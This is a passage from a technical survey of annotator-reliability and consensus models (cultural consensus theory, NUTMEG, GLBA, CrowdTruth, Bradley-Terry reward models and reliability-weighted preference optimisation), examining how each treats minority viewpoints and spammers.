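Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, give a more general model for yes-or-no questions. Each person has a *hit rate* *H*, the probability of answering yes when the correct answer is yes, and a *false-alarm rate* *F*, the probability of answering yes when the correct answer is no. The parts of the model correspond to those of a two-label Dawid-Skene model.

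| Batchelder and Romney | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|
| Answer key | True labels of all the items |
| Share of questions whose answer is yes | Prevalence of yes |
| Hit rate *Hⱼ* | θ*ⱼ*(yes, yes) |
| False-alarm rate *Fⱼ* | θ*ⱼ*(no, yes) |
| Common truth | Shared-truth assumption |
| Local independence | Conditional independence |
| Homogeneity of items | One error matrix per annotator for all items |
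| Reversible answer key | Mirror-image solutions |

With these substitutions, Batchelder and Romney's formula for the probability of everyone's responses to one question is one item's factor in the Dawid-Skene likelihood. The version with competence and guessing is a special case. If *gⱼ* is the probability that person *j* guesses yes, then

*Hⱼ* = *Dⱼ* + (1 − *Dⱼ*)*gⱼ*

*Fⱼ* = (1 − *Dⱼ*)*gⱼ*

This is also MACE's model for two labels, published 25 years before MACE.

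The models differ less than the methods used to fit them. Batchelder and Romney's software could fit the full model to at most six people at a time, so for larger groups they used how often each pair of people agreed. These agreement rates also provide a check that Dawid and Skene's method lacks. If everyone shares one answer key, a single pattern, or *factor*, should account for most of the agreement. Among the 41 students, the largest factor was about five times as large as the next (13.95 against 2.71). If the second factor is also large, Romney and colleagues conclude that the data violate the model's assumptions, possibly because the people come from different cultures.

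### Several answer keys

The next step was to let each culture have its own key. Anders and colleagues, whose model for sliders appeared earlier, credit the yes-or-no version to work by Anders and Batchelder in 2012. With competence and guessing, such a model can be written as

Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = yes) = *Dⱼtᵢₕ* + (1 − *Dⱼ*)*gⱼ*

where *h* is the group that person *j* belongs to, and *tᵢₕ* is 1 if that group's answer to question *i* is yes and 0 if it is no. Nobody tells the model who belongs to which group. It estimates membership together with the answer keys and competences. Anders, Alario and Batchelder, in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, describe software that also estimates response biases and the difficulty of each question.

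The researcher still has to choose the number of groups, and correlations between people help with this choice. When everyone shares a single consensus, the correlation between two people is the product of each person's correlation with that consensus. Anders and colleagues prove that, when their slider model has several consensuses, this product is also multiplied by the correlation between the two people's keys. That correlation is 1 for people in the same group and lower for people in different groups, which produces additional factors.

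In the earlier example of three error-free annotators from one opinion group and two from another, the size of the additional factor depends only on how often the groups differ.

| Share of items that are divisive | Correlation between the two keys | Largest factor | Next factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 4.76 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

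When half the items are divisive, the two factors match the sizes of the two groups. When only 5% of the items are divisive, the second factor is so small that ordinary mistakes could hide it. Anders and colleagues warn that the method can miss a group that is small or whose answers closely resemble another group's. A dataset with a few contested safety questions among hundreds of obvious ones could therefore appear to have a single consensus.

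To choose the number of groups, Anders and colleagues plot the factors by size and count those that stand out. They then fit models with about that many groups and run a posterior predictive check on each, comparing the factors from 500 artificial datasets with those from the real data. They choose the smallest number of groups that reproduces the real pattern, although the researcher must judge whether the patterns match. They tried this on simulated data from three groups of 20 people who rated 30 items. Models with one or two groups failed the check, and the three-group model put all 60 people in the right group. A four-group model also passed, but left its fourth group empty.

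*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents an *infinite deep latent construct* version of the theory, which infers the number of groups from the data. It does this with a *Dirichlet process*, a prior that allows any number of groups. It also replaces each group's list of answers with a formula. A neural network turns each item, such as a joke or a face, into a list of numbers, and each group has its own weights for those numbers. The model can therefore predict what a group would say about an item that nobody has rated.

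Gürkan and Suchow applied the model to 40 sets of ratings of faces, jokes, foods, leaders and risks, leaving out topics they considered fully objective or fully subjective. They found more than one group in every dataset, with an average of 4.82. Allowing several groups raised the share of variance the model explained from 33% to 41%, but the number of groups is weaker evidence of communities with a shared view than it seems. For jokes, they found 12 groups, but the model predicted ratings no better than with one group (27% of the variance in both cases). For 19 nutrition experts, they found two groups, again without any gain. If tastes in humour vary gradually from person to person, a model that can only describe groups will still divide people into groups, and those groups need not share a view.

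### NUTMEG

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, brought the idea to language data by extending MACE. In their model, the researcher assigns each annotator to a group in advance, for example by age or gender. Each item has a true label for each group, with all labels equally likely beforehand. As in MACE, a switch decides whether an annotator spams each time they label an item. Annotators who are not spamming give their own group's true label, so the probability of a response is

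Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = *l*) = *cⱼ*[*l* = *tᵢₕ*] + (1 − *cⱼ*)*gⱼ*(*l*)

where *tᵢₕ* is now the true label of item *i* for annotator *j*'s group *h*. The rest of the formula, including the competence *cⱼ*, is unchanged from MACE.

Ivey and colleagues fit the model with *variational Bayes*. Like EM, this method alternates between calculating the probability of each true label and switch setting, and updating its estimates of each annotator's competence and spamming habits. Unlike EM, it keeps a probability distribution for each of these annotator estimates instead of a single best value. To make the calculation manageable, it approximates the full posterior with simpler distributions that treat the unknowns as independent. The prior favours competences near 0 and 1, as in MACE.

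In this formula, each annotator belongs to one group, and the prior over a group's label for an item is uniform, regardless of the other groups' labels. Fitting NUTMEG is therefore equivalent to fitting MACE to each group separately, except for an optional step for items that a group did not label. For each such item, NUTMEG finds other items on which the remaining groups had the same estimated labels as on this one, and averages the missing group's posteriors for those items.

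### What the simulations found

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a larger group and 20% in a smaller one. Each of the 500 yes-or-no items received five labels, so each annotator labelled about 17 items. The researchers varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 100% and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%, and compared NUTMEG with majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related models.

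All the methods recovered the larger group's labels well. As the share of divisive items rose, NUTMEG continued to recover most of the smaller group's labels, while the other five methods recovered fewer and fewer. NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Someone who used MACE on such data might wrongly conclude that they had hired poor annotators.

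The simulation suits NUTMEG because everyone's group is known and members of a group disagree only when they spam. Even so, the smaller group's labels were less accurate than the larger group's, because few of its members labeled each item. With five annotators drawn at random, about a third of the items have nobody from the smaller group and another 41% have only one. When that person answers carelessly, no other member can correct the mistake.

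This helps explain why NUTMEG overestimated the number of divisive items when there were few and underestimated it when nearly all items were divisive. Suppose the groups agree on everything, but a lone member of the smaller group spams a quarter of the time by guessing between two labels. That person will give the wrong answer to one item in eight, and the model will tend to count each of those answers as the group's sincere view. A small amount of estimated disagreement is therefore not good evidence that the groups disagree.

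In a second simulation, a fifth of the items were divisive and annotators spammed 10% of the time on average. When the smaller group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of that group's labels. When it made up 10%, 15 labels per item recovered slightly less. Both designs average 1.5 annotators from the smaller group per item, and that number seems to matter more than the total number of labels. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because copying the larger group's labels would be right 80% of the time.

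Ivey and colleagues recommend making sure that each group labels enough items instead of buying more labels overall. If a project can choose who labels what, it needs only three labels per item to get three from a group that makes up 10% of annotators. With random assignment, it would need 30 labels per item to get three from that group on average.

### Politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real labels from POPQUORN, a dataset in which annotators of known age, gender, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to yes (3 or more) or no, and ran NUTMEG separately for each of the four characteristics. They then trained a classifier with one output per group and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each output's predictions with the label distributions of new annotators from the same group.

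On politeness, the classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to the new annotators' answers than classifiers trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. On offensiveness, the differences between methods were not significant. Ivey and colleagues think this suggests that opinions about offence did not vary systematically between the groups. They read the texts and found that most seemed highly subjective, but in ways not necessarily related to demographics. For example, people could disagree about an encouraging remark containing a swear word, or an unkind one that might be sarcastic.

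The politeness result shows that NUTMEG's labels can be useful, but it does not show which part of the method helped. The classifiers trained on majority votes and MACE's labels gave every group the same prediction, so NUTMEG's advantage over them could come entirely from having separate groups. The study did not compare NUTMEG with a majority vote within each group, which would have shown whether modelling spamming adds anything. The result also does not conflict with the success of vote shares described earlier, because the classifier trained on raw labels learned a separate output for each annotator, and many annotators had labelled few items.

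Reducing the ratings to two labels can also make differences in response style look like differences in judgment. If older annotators avoid the bottom of a scale, more of their ratings will reach 3, and NUTMEG may infer that they find more texts polite. Oravecz and colleagues describe a similar problem in knowledge surveys, where men and women differ in how willing they are to guess, and simple scoring counts this as a difference in what they know.

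### Groups from demographics or from behaviour

Ivey and colleagues note that NUTMEG could also use groups inferred from annotators' behaviour, though they did not test this. Inferred groups need no personal data and can join people who think alike but have little else in common. However, inferring them requires annotators who have labelled many of the same items. In the first NUTMEG simulation, two annotators shared less than one item on average, so their agreement rate would be almost useless. Demographic groups avoid this problem because the researcher already knows each annotator's group.

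*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way of inferring groups on 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. The method measures each pair of annotators' agreement on the items both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa, then uses *k-means*, a standard clustering algorithm, to group annotators who agree with one another. Each group's majority label becomes a training target, so a classifier learns the views of a few groups instead of dozens of individuals.

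Fifteen of the datasets had more annotators than labels per item, which made clustering possible. Belay and colleagues trained one classifier per group and combined the predictions by vote. The combined predictions were better than those of a classifier trained on majority labels in 11 of the 15 datasets. However, the three largest gains may have little to do with annotators' perspectives. They came from Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech, where the majority-label classifiers scored 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4 out of 100. Always choosing the most common label would give almost exactly the same scores, so these majority-label classifiers had probably failed to learn the task.

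The study also cannot show that the groups hold different views. It sets the number of groups to the smallest number of labels that any item has, usually three, so it would divide the annotators into that many groups even if they all thought alike. It scores the combined predictions against majority-vote labels, so preserving a minority's opinion would not improve the score when the minority was outvoted. The results are better evidence that clustering helps when some annotators have labelled too few items to train their own classifiers.

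### Dissenters, overlapping groups and organised spam

Giving each group its own true label keeps other groups from outvoting it, but members can still be outvoted within their own group. Ivey and colleagues call any departure from the group's label "spam", whether or not it is careless. As in MACE, someone who sincerely disagrees with their group on 20% of yes-or-no items would appear to spam on 40% of all yes-or-no items.

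The problem is worse when opinions cut across the chosen groups. Suppose that 60% of men and 60% of women prefer the AI response that rejects physically disciplining a pet, and the rest prefer the one that lists methods. A model with groups for men and women would give both groups the same true label and treat 40% of each as mistaken, so the item would not appear divisive. A model that infers groups could find the two camps if their members also agreed on other items, but it would have no group for someone whose views nobody else in the dataset shares.

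People also belong to several groups at once. Ivey and colleagues ran a separate model for each characteristic, so each item has one true label for women and another for older people. If the two differ, a 60-year-old woman's answer must count as spam in one of the models. Combining the characteristics would avoid the contradiction but leave too few people in each group. Two genders, four age bands, four racial groups and three levels of education make 96 combinations, so a pool of 150 annotators would average fewer than two for each.

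Inferring groups does not fully solve this either. *When there is more than one answer key*, a study by Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues of beliefs about bleeding after childbirth in Bangladesh, points out that a person can draw on more than one source of knowledge, such as experience, other people and school. But the mixture model of Anders and colleagues assigns each person to a single key. If it gives someone a 60% probability of belonging to one group, that reflects uncertainty about which group is right, not an estimate that the person shares 60% of that group's views.

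Spammers who work together are even harder to distinguish from a real group. Anders and colleagues report that their model can recover a group of only six people who rate 30 items. Six accounts that followed the same script would look like such a group, with very high competence. Suppose the script is a random list of 30 yes-or-no answers. If the accounts form a group, its answer key could be any of 2³⁰ lists, so the probability of these responses is 1 in 2³⁰. If they are guessing independently, the probability is only 1 in 2¹⁸⁰. A model that allows both explanations will almost certainly classify the accounts as a new group.

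Cruder spam is easier to catch. If all six accounts always answer yes, the model can predict their responses with near certainty from that habit alone, without a special answer key. The bots that marked every podcast clip as "happy" were of this kind.

Demographic groups offer some protection from scripted answers, because accounts scattered across real groups will disagree with the other members and receive low competence scores. But if the six accounts all claim to belong to the same small group, they can determine which labels the model infers as true for that group, and its real members will then look like spammers. In either kind of model, agreement within a group shows only that its members' answers have a common source.

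### When demographics explain little

The main objection to demographic groups is that they often predict labels poorly. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies, demographics explained a substantial part of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Their own results for offensiveness fit the objection. An annotator's last 20 answers may be a much better guide to her next answer than the fact that she is a woman in her thirties.

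However, a group effect that is weak on average can still be strong on particular items. If two groups differ on 5% of a dataset and agree on the rest, group membership explains little of the overall variation but nearly all of the disagreement on that 5%. Ivey and colleagues cite research in which conservative annotators were less likely than others to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A platform that moderates such language has reason to examine that difference even if annotators' politics hardly affects the labels on most posts.

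This reply supports grouping annotators by demographics where there is a specific reason to expect a difference, but not splitting every dataset by whatever characteristics were recorded. Unnecessary groups can make the labels less accurate. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and share one truth, their majority is right 94% of the time. If the model puts one of them in a separate group, that group's label is right only 80% of the time, and some of its errors will look like differences of opinion. Researchers could test for this by randomly shuffling the group memberships and refitting the model. If the shuffled groups appear to disagree as much as the real ones, the demographic groups have added nothing.

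## Reliability defined without a true label

NUTMEG and the cultural consensus models estimate a separate true label for each group on every item. Other models estimate no true label and infer each annotator's reliability only from which annotators agree with each other. This approach is attractive for evoked emotion because a sincere report cannot be wrong.

### Schools of thought

*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) assumes that a reliable annotator gives answers similar to many other people's on most tasks. It also assumes that the answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters, or "schools of thought". A task here is usually a set of questions, such as which of 12 images show a computer. Even random answers to a single yes-or-no question would form two large clusters.

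For any two annotators, the model converts the distance between their answers to a task into a probability that they belong to the same cluster. Adding up one annotator's probabilities gives the expected size of that person's cluster, which the model splits into two factors:

expected cluster size = λ*ᵢ* × μ*ₖ* + error

Here λᵢ is the reliability of annotator *i* and μₖ is the clarity of task *k*. The fitted values are those that best reproduce the cluster sizes of all annotators on all tasks.

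Tian and Zhu tested this on 402 online workers who each did nine tasks. The workers picked out images showing a certain kind of thing, counted objects in pictures, and chose the six most beautiful of 12 images.

| Task | Clarity |
|---|---|
| Count 5 people | 69.4 |
| Find the sky | 52.3 |
| Find buildings | 52.0 |
| Count 8 animals | 34.8 |
| Find computers | 28.1 |
| Count 65 human-like figures | 13.9 |
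| Choose beautiful images, first set | 12.4 |
| Choose beautiful images, second set | 11.8 |
| Count 27 apples | 10.2 |

An annotator with a reliability of 5 has an expected cluster of about 262 people for the sky and 59 for the second set of beautiful images. On the beauty tasks, almost everyone gave a different answer, and the clusters were barely visible. Counting apples still scored lower on clarity than judging beauty, although the number of apples is a fact. Clarity, like GLAD's difficulty parameter, cannot distinguish a hard task from a subjective one.

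The reliability scores carried over between tasks. Tian and Zhu estimated them from the five image-choice tasks, and in most comparisons the most reliable annotators' counts varied much less than those of the least reliable. This suggests that careless people are careless on many tasks, but it is weak evidence about judgements of beauty, because the factorisation gives more weight to clearer tasks. With the clarity values above, the two beauty tasks would contribute less than 5% of a typical person's score.

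The picture of human-like figures illustrates how the model measures reliability. Most people tried to count all 65 figures, but a small group answered zero, presumably because drawings are not humans. That is a defensible school of thought, but the model always ranks its members lower because their cluster is smaller. Tian and Zhu reply that trusting the majority is a mild assumption, since the purpose of crowdsourcing is to ask the crowd. The assumption worked well for counting. The ten most reliable annotators gave 65, 5, 8 and 26 for the four pictures, while the medians for all 402 annotators were 60, 5, 8 and 24.

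### Reliability and regularity

Tian and Zhu's score cannot separate careless annotators from unusual ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2017) tried to separate them with two scores in *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data*. *Reliability* is how likely a person is to answer seriously, and *regularity* is how often that person agrees with other people's serious answers. Their model, *gated latent beta allocation* (GLBA), has four parts.

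1. **Agreement.** Each pair of people who rated an image either agrees or disagrees. Two ratings agree if they are within 20 percentile points of each other among all the ratings in the dataset. A 5 and a 6 disagree if each makes up 25% of all ratings, but a 1 and a 3 agree if 1s, 2s and 3s make up only 5% each.
2. **A reliability switch.** Whenever person *j* rates an image, a hidden switch is on with probability τ*ⱼ*, which is *j*'s reliability. If it is on, the answer is serious.
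3. **Regularity.** For each image, person *i* has a probability *Jᵢ* of agreeing with a serious answer. It comes from a *beta distribution*, a flexible distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with parameters α*ᵢ* and β*ᵢ*. Its average, α*ᵢ*/(α*ᵢ* + β*ᵢ*), is *i*'s regularity.
4. **Chance.** If *j*'s switch is off, *i* can agree with *j* only by luck, with probability γ. The researcher chooses γ in advance.

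The probability that *i* agrees with *j* about an image is therefore *Jᵢ* if *j* answered seriously and γ otherwise. Ye and colleagues fit the model with variational EM.

A viewer might look carefully at every picture but love storms and dislike parties. Ye and colleagues intend this viewer to have a reliability near 1 and a regularity near 0, and someone who moves the slider at random to have a reliability near 0. A project could then remove the random rater and keep the careful one.

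The equations make this hard to achieve. Agreement is mutual, but in the model it depends on one person's regularity and the other's reliability. The model therefore estimates our viewer's reliability from whether other people agree with her, given their regularity and not her own. Suppose γ is 0.4 and three people with a regularity of 0.7 all disagree with her about a picture of a party. Each disagreement has a probability of 0.3 if she is serious and 0.6 if she is not, so together they divide the odds that she is serious by eight. The same three disagreements would lower the odds equally for someone who had moved the slider at random. To look serious among people like these, she would have to agree with them about 55% of the time.

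In the model, disagreement counts less against an annotator when an image divides everyone. If the other three had only a 0.3 probability of agreeing with serious answers to that picture, their disagreement with her would slightly raise the odds that she was serious. Ye and colleagues also describe a symmetrical version that uses both people's regularity and could attribute her disagreements to unusual taste, but they fit the other version because it is simpler.

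### Finding spammers among image ratings

Ye and colleagues applied GLBA to ratings of images from the internet. Online workers, paid about $1.40 an hour, reported how they felt while looking at each image. The researchers kept only images with at least four raters, which left 47,688 responses from 2,039 people on 11,038 images. There was little consensus. Even for valence, one of the two scales with the most agreement, the variance among ratings of the same image was about 70% of the variance across all images.

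With no correct answers to check against, Ye and colleagues inspected each person's ratings by eye and flagged as likely spammers about 200 people whose ratings were extreme, skewed, or closely correlated across scales. They then ranked everyone by GLBA's reliability score for valence. All of the 20 lowest-ranked people were among those flagged, as were 95% of the lowest 40 and 78% of the lowest 60. Ranking people by how little time they spent was much less precise, and the Dawid-Skene model did worse still.

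These results show that GLBA can find people with suspicious patterns of ratings. They are weaker evidence that it finds spammers, because it could also have flagged someone with strong feelings or a habit of using the ends of the scale. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that GLBA also misses careful spammers, so some of the people who seemed to be false alarms may have been real spammers.

The comparison also put the Dawid-Skene model at a disadvantage. The model needs categories, so Ye and colleagues divided the nine-point scale into low, neutral and high. If the neutral category covers only ratings within half a point of 5, as in their example, a person who always answers 9 looks the same as one who always answers 6. This removes the extremes that helped the researchers flag people, while GLBA used the full scale. Most images also had only four to eight ratings, which is few for estimating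 error matrices. Ye and colleagues add that most of the images have no true label. All of these could have contributed to the poor result, and the test cannot separate their effects.

In a second test, which didn't use the hand-picked flags, Ye and colleagues added ten simulated spammers who each rated 50 images at random from the overall distribution of ratings. They repeated this ten times. More than half of the simulated spammers had a reliability of 0.2 or less, and none reached 0.6. This is good evidence that GLBA detects people who ignore the images. A similar test with simulated people of consistent but unusual taste would have shown whether GLBA also gives them low reliability.

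Dropping everyone with a reliability score below 0.3 would discard about 10,000 of the 47,688 responses, and a cutoff of 0.5 would discard about half. If the model gives low scores to people who are unusual rather than careless, many of the discarded answers could be sincere.

Ye and colleagues admit that GLBA allows only one main pattern of serious responses, so members of a smaller group that consistently responds differently "may be absorbed into the spammer group". They conclude that the method is not well justified for culturally sensitive data.

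Luo and colleagues used GLBA for BoLD, their collection of film clips. They permanently excluded annotators with low reliability scores and weighted the remaining numerical ratings by reliability. They found that valence ratings differed between Asian, White and African American annotators, but GLBA assumes that such differences have little influence. Comparing the three groups' exclusion rates would show whether the filter removed annotators from one group more often.

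The two scores can also be confused in practice. One figure in Ye and colleagues' paper shows "malicious" annotators selected for their low regularity, although the model defines spammers by low reliability. A later overview, *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023), describes the method as a way to exclude "highly subjective" data from uninformative participants, although the regularity score was meant to protect subjective data from exclusion.

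### CrowdTruth

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, make a stronger claim, that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely related to consensus. In one of their examples, annotators chose which medical relation was expressed by a sentence reporting that patients with kidney failure who receive gadolinium agents show signs of a fibrosis. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings are reasonable. Aroyo and Welty therefore treat disagreement as information, since it can mean that the sentence is vague, that the labels overlap, or that an annotator is doing a poor job. They also argue that more detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because such guidelines force annotators to make choices they may not believe in.

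The examples support the claim that a sentence can have several reasonable labels, but not the claim that truth is a matter of consensus. Aroyo and Welty themselves report that medical experts often marked relations that a sentence did not express, because they already knew the relations were true. This counts as a mistake only if the sentence has a meaning that readers can get wrong.

Their method, CrowdTruth, measures the quality of items, annotators and labels together. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, give the current formulas. When each annotator picks one label, they amount to this:

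- An item's quality is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on it.
- An annotator's quality is their average agreement with other individuals, multiplied by their average agreement with everyone else's combined votes.
- A label's quality is the probability that one annotator chooses it, given that another has.

The quality scores for items, annotators and labels all start at 1. The method then recalculates each score, giving more weight to those of higher quality, until the scores stabilize. It also scores each possible label for an item rather than choosing a single one. A label's score for an item is the share of annotators who chose it, weighted by their quality.

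The weighting is meant to stop vague items from unfairly lowering good annotators' scores. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 19 annotators who choose one label and one who chooses another. In the first round, the item's quality is 0.90 and the dissenter's agreement is zero. If the 20 had split evenly, the item's quality would have been 0.47, so it would have counted about half as much towards their scores. CrowdTruth therefore penalises people most for dissenting alone. That makes sense if the dissenter misread a plain sentence, but much less sense if annotators were asked how a picture made them feel.

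The earlier example of two opinion groups, now with half the items divisive, shows how these methods treat a larger minority. The table gives the smaller group's share of influence on the divisive items if each vote is weighted in proportion to the annotator's score.

| Method | Smaller group's influence |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | 40% |
| Tian and Zhu | 38% |
| CrowdTruth | 34% |
| Dawid-Skene | 0% |

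Dropping the true label matters here because Tian and Zhu's model and CrowdTruth both rate the smaller group as less reliable without eliminating its influence.

Aroyo and Welty add a safeguard for such groups. They label an annotator low quality only if that person regularly disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other annotator. This protects annotators who share a minority view, but not one who dissents alone. Belay and colleagues apply the same idea when they use pairwise agreement to sort annotators into groups.

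### Known spammers

Aroyo and Welty report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators. A later test was much less favourable. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still included known spammers' answers and found two: DICES-350, with 19 rejected annotators, and a survey of online workers' opinions, with 40 spammers among 207 people. They removed the annotators who scored lowest on CrowdTruth, MACE or average kappa, and checked how many people each method had classified correctly.

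On the survey, no method did better than keeping every annotator. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa helped a little when they removed only the worst few per cent of annotators, while CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of answers fastest, which suggests that it was removing sincere dissenters.

Most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The ones who stood out were less random than other annotators and tended to repeat one answer. An annotator who always gives the most common answer agrees with many people and so gets high agreement scores. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated such annotators, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to detect them, although both were good at detecting simulated annotators who answered at random. Ye and colleagues tested GLBA on simulated spammers who answered at random, so their results may overstate how well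 it handles real ones.

The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the spammer labels are themselves judgements. In DICES-350, giving every conversation the same label was one reason for removing annotators, so unsurprisingly some known spammers had fixed answers. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a careless annotator will disagree with the others.

### Agreement under another name

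Suppose four annotators always give the same yes-or-no answers, and a fifth differs from them on half the items. The fifth may be flipping a coin or may sincerely see those items differently. The agreement rate between each pair of annotators is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these rates has to give the fifth annotator the same score either way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement measures therefore reward projects for removing dissenters and count manufactured consensus as quality.

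This criticism is less convincing when items have correct answers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) shows that, if classifiers' errors are independent, the covariances between their answers can be used to rank them by accuracy, averaged over the two labels, without the true labels. The calculation reduces a table of covariances to one number per classifier, much as Tian and Zhu reduce cluster sizes to one number per annotator. When items have no correct answers, the same calculation ranks people by how typical their answers are.

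*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a recent test for AI judges, gives evidence of both. It replaces one of three human labels for each item with a language model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show that alpha has not fallen by more than a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as 1 minus the original alpha. Agreement was a good substitute for accuracy on photographs of objects with known labels, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

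Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of annotators with different correct labels. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even though its labels were right by the smaller group's standards. On DICES-350, four real models passed when the test drew on all annotators together. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

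## Preference labels and the reliability of those who give them

Reliability scores have practical consequences when they decide how much each person's choices count in training an AI system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of turning choices between two responses, A and B, into a reward model. The *Bradley-Terry model* assumes that each response has a hidden score *r*, its *reward*, and that the difference between the two rewards determines how often people choose A:

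Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% probability of choosing the higher-reward option over the other (the two are tied), a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so we can infer only the difference between rewards from choices.

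The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. When developers later use it to train the AI system, they add a penalty for straying too far from the system's earlier behaviour. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the system on the choices without a separate reward model, but still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

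The formula has no term for the annotator. It assumes that all annotators have the same rewards and that their choices differ only by chance. This is the same shared-truth assumption, but with a score for each response instead of a true label for each pair.

### What one number per annotator can express

Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each annotator *j* a number β*ⱼ*, which multiplies the reward difference:

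Pr(*j* prefers A to B) = σ(β*ⱼ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose that responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| β*ⱼ* | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 27% | 12% |

An annotator with a large β follows the shared ranking closely, one with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative β reverses the whole ranking. β cannot represent any other ranking, because it multiplies every difference in reward by the same number. For an annotator who always puts B first, A second and C last, the best-fitting β with these rewards is about 0.76. The model therefore treats a perfectly consistent person as a noisy follower of the shared ranking, and predicts that they choose A over B 68% of the time, although they always choose B.

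An older model, CrowdBT, has the same limitation. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains, it gives each annotator a "qualification" between 0 and 1. An annotator at 1 follows the shared rewards, one at 0.5 chooses at random, and one at 0 reverses the ranking. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), which tests several such models, describes annotators with very small parameters as unreliable and their comparisons as nearly random. But an annotator can also get a small parameter by having an unusual ranking.

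Liu and colleagues also object to using a single β for every kind of prompt, because an annotator may judge code well and medical advice badly. Some newer models let β vary with the kind of prompt, but within each kind it can still represent only noise or reversal.

### Two groups read as one mild preference

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to B with a reward difference of 2, and the other 40% prefer B by the same amount. Members of the larger group choose A 88.1% of the time and members of the smaller group 11.9% of the time, so the share of all choices that go to A is

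0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

A model with one reward per response converts 57.6% into a reward difference of log(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31. The difference would be the same if everyone had a slight preference for A, which nobody in this population has.

Annotator parameters solve the problem here, with a β of 1 for the larger group and −1 for the smaller, but only because the groups disagree on every pair. If they disagreed on only half the pairs, the best-fitting β for the smaller group would be 0, and its choices would have no effect on the rewards. A Dawid-Skene model also gave the smaller group's labels no weight when half the items were divisive.

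The figure of 0.31 also differs from the average of the two groups' reward differences, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The two can even have opposite signs. If the smaller group prefers B by 4 instead of 2, the average is −0.4, which favours B, but 53.6% of the choices still go to A. It is debatable whether averaging makes sense, because a large difference in this model means that someone chooses consistently, not that they care a lot.

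In practice, a small reward difference does not even indicate that annotators disagree about a pair. In the study of diverging preferences discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested whether small reward differences identified the pairs that strongly divided annotators. The differences did so slightly worse than chance, even when they trained the models on every individual label instead of majority votes. This is probably because a reward model learns from features that many pairs share, such as length, and can therefore assign a large reward difference to a pair on which people disagree.

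### Reliability-guided training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues apply a Dawid-Skene model to preference labels. Their method, *Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization* (RGPO), treats each vote as a preference for response A, a preference for response B or a tie, and fits a three-label model by EM. The true label is the preference between the two responses, which they call the "latent true preference".

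An annotator's reliability here is the average of the three diagonal entries in their error matrix. Someone who never calls a tie has a 0 in the entry for ties, so their reliability cannot exceed 0.67 even if they always pick the right winner when there is one. The average reliability in MultiPref is 0.646, so some of the variation in reliability may reflect how readily people call ties.

The model's most probable label then replaces the votes. If that label is a tie, RGPO drops the pair. Otherwise the winner becomes the preferred response in training, and a second step decides how much the pair counts. RGPO sets aside the tie votes, weights the others in proportion to reliability, and calculates the entropy *H* of the weighted split. The pair's consistency is *s* = 1 − *H*, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even one. The training weight is

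*w* = ½(tanh(*s*/λ) + 1)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 and λ is a setting, normally 1. Training multiplies the pair's DPO loss by *w*, so pairs with low weights change the system less.

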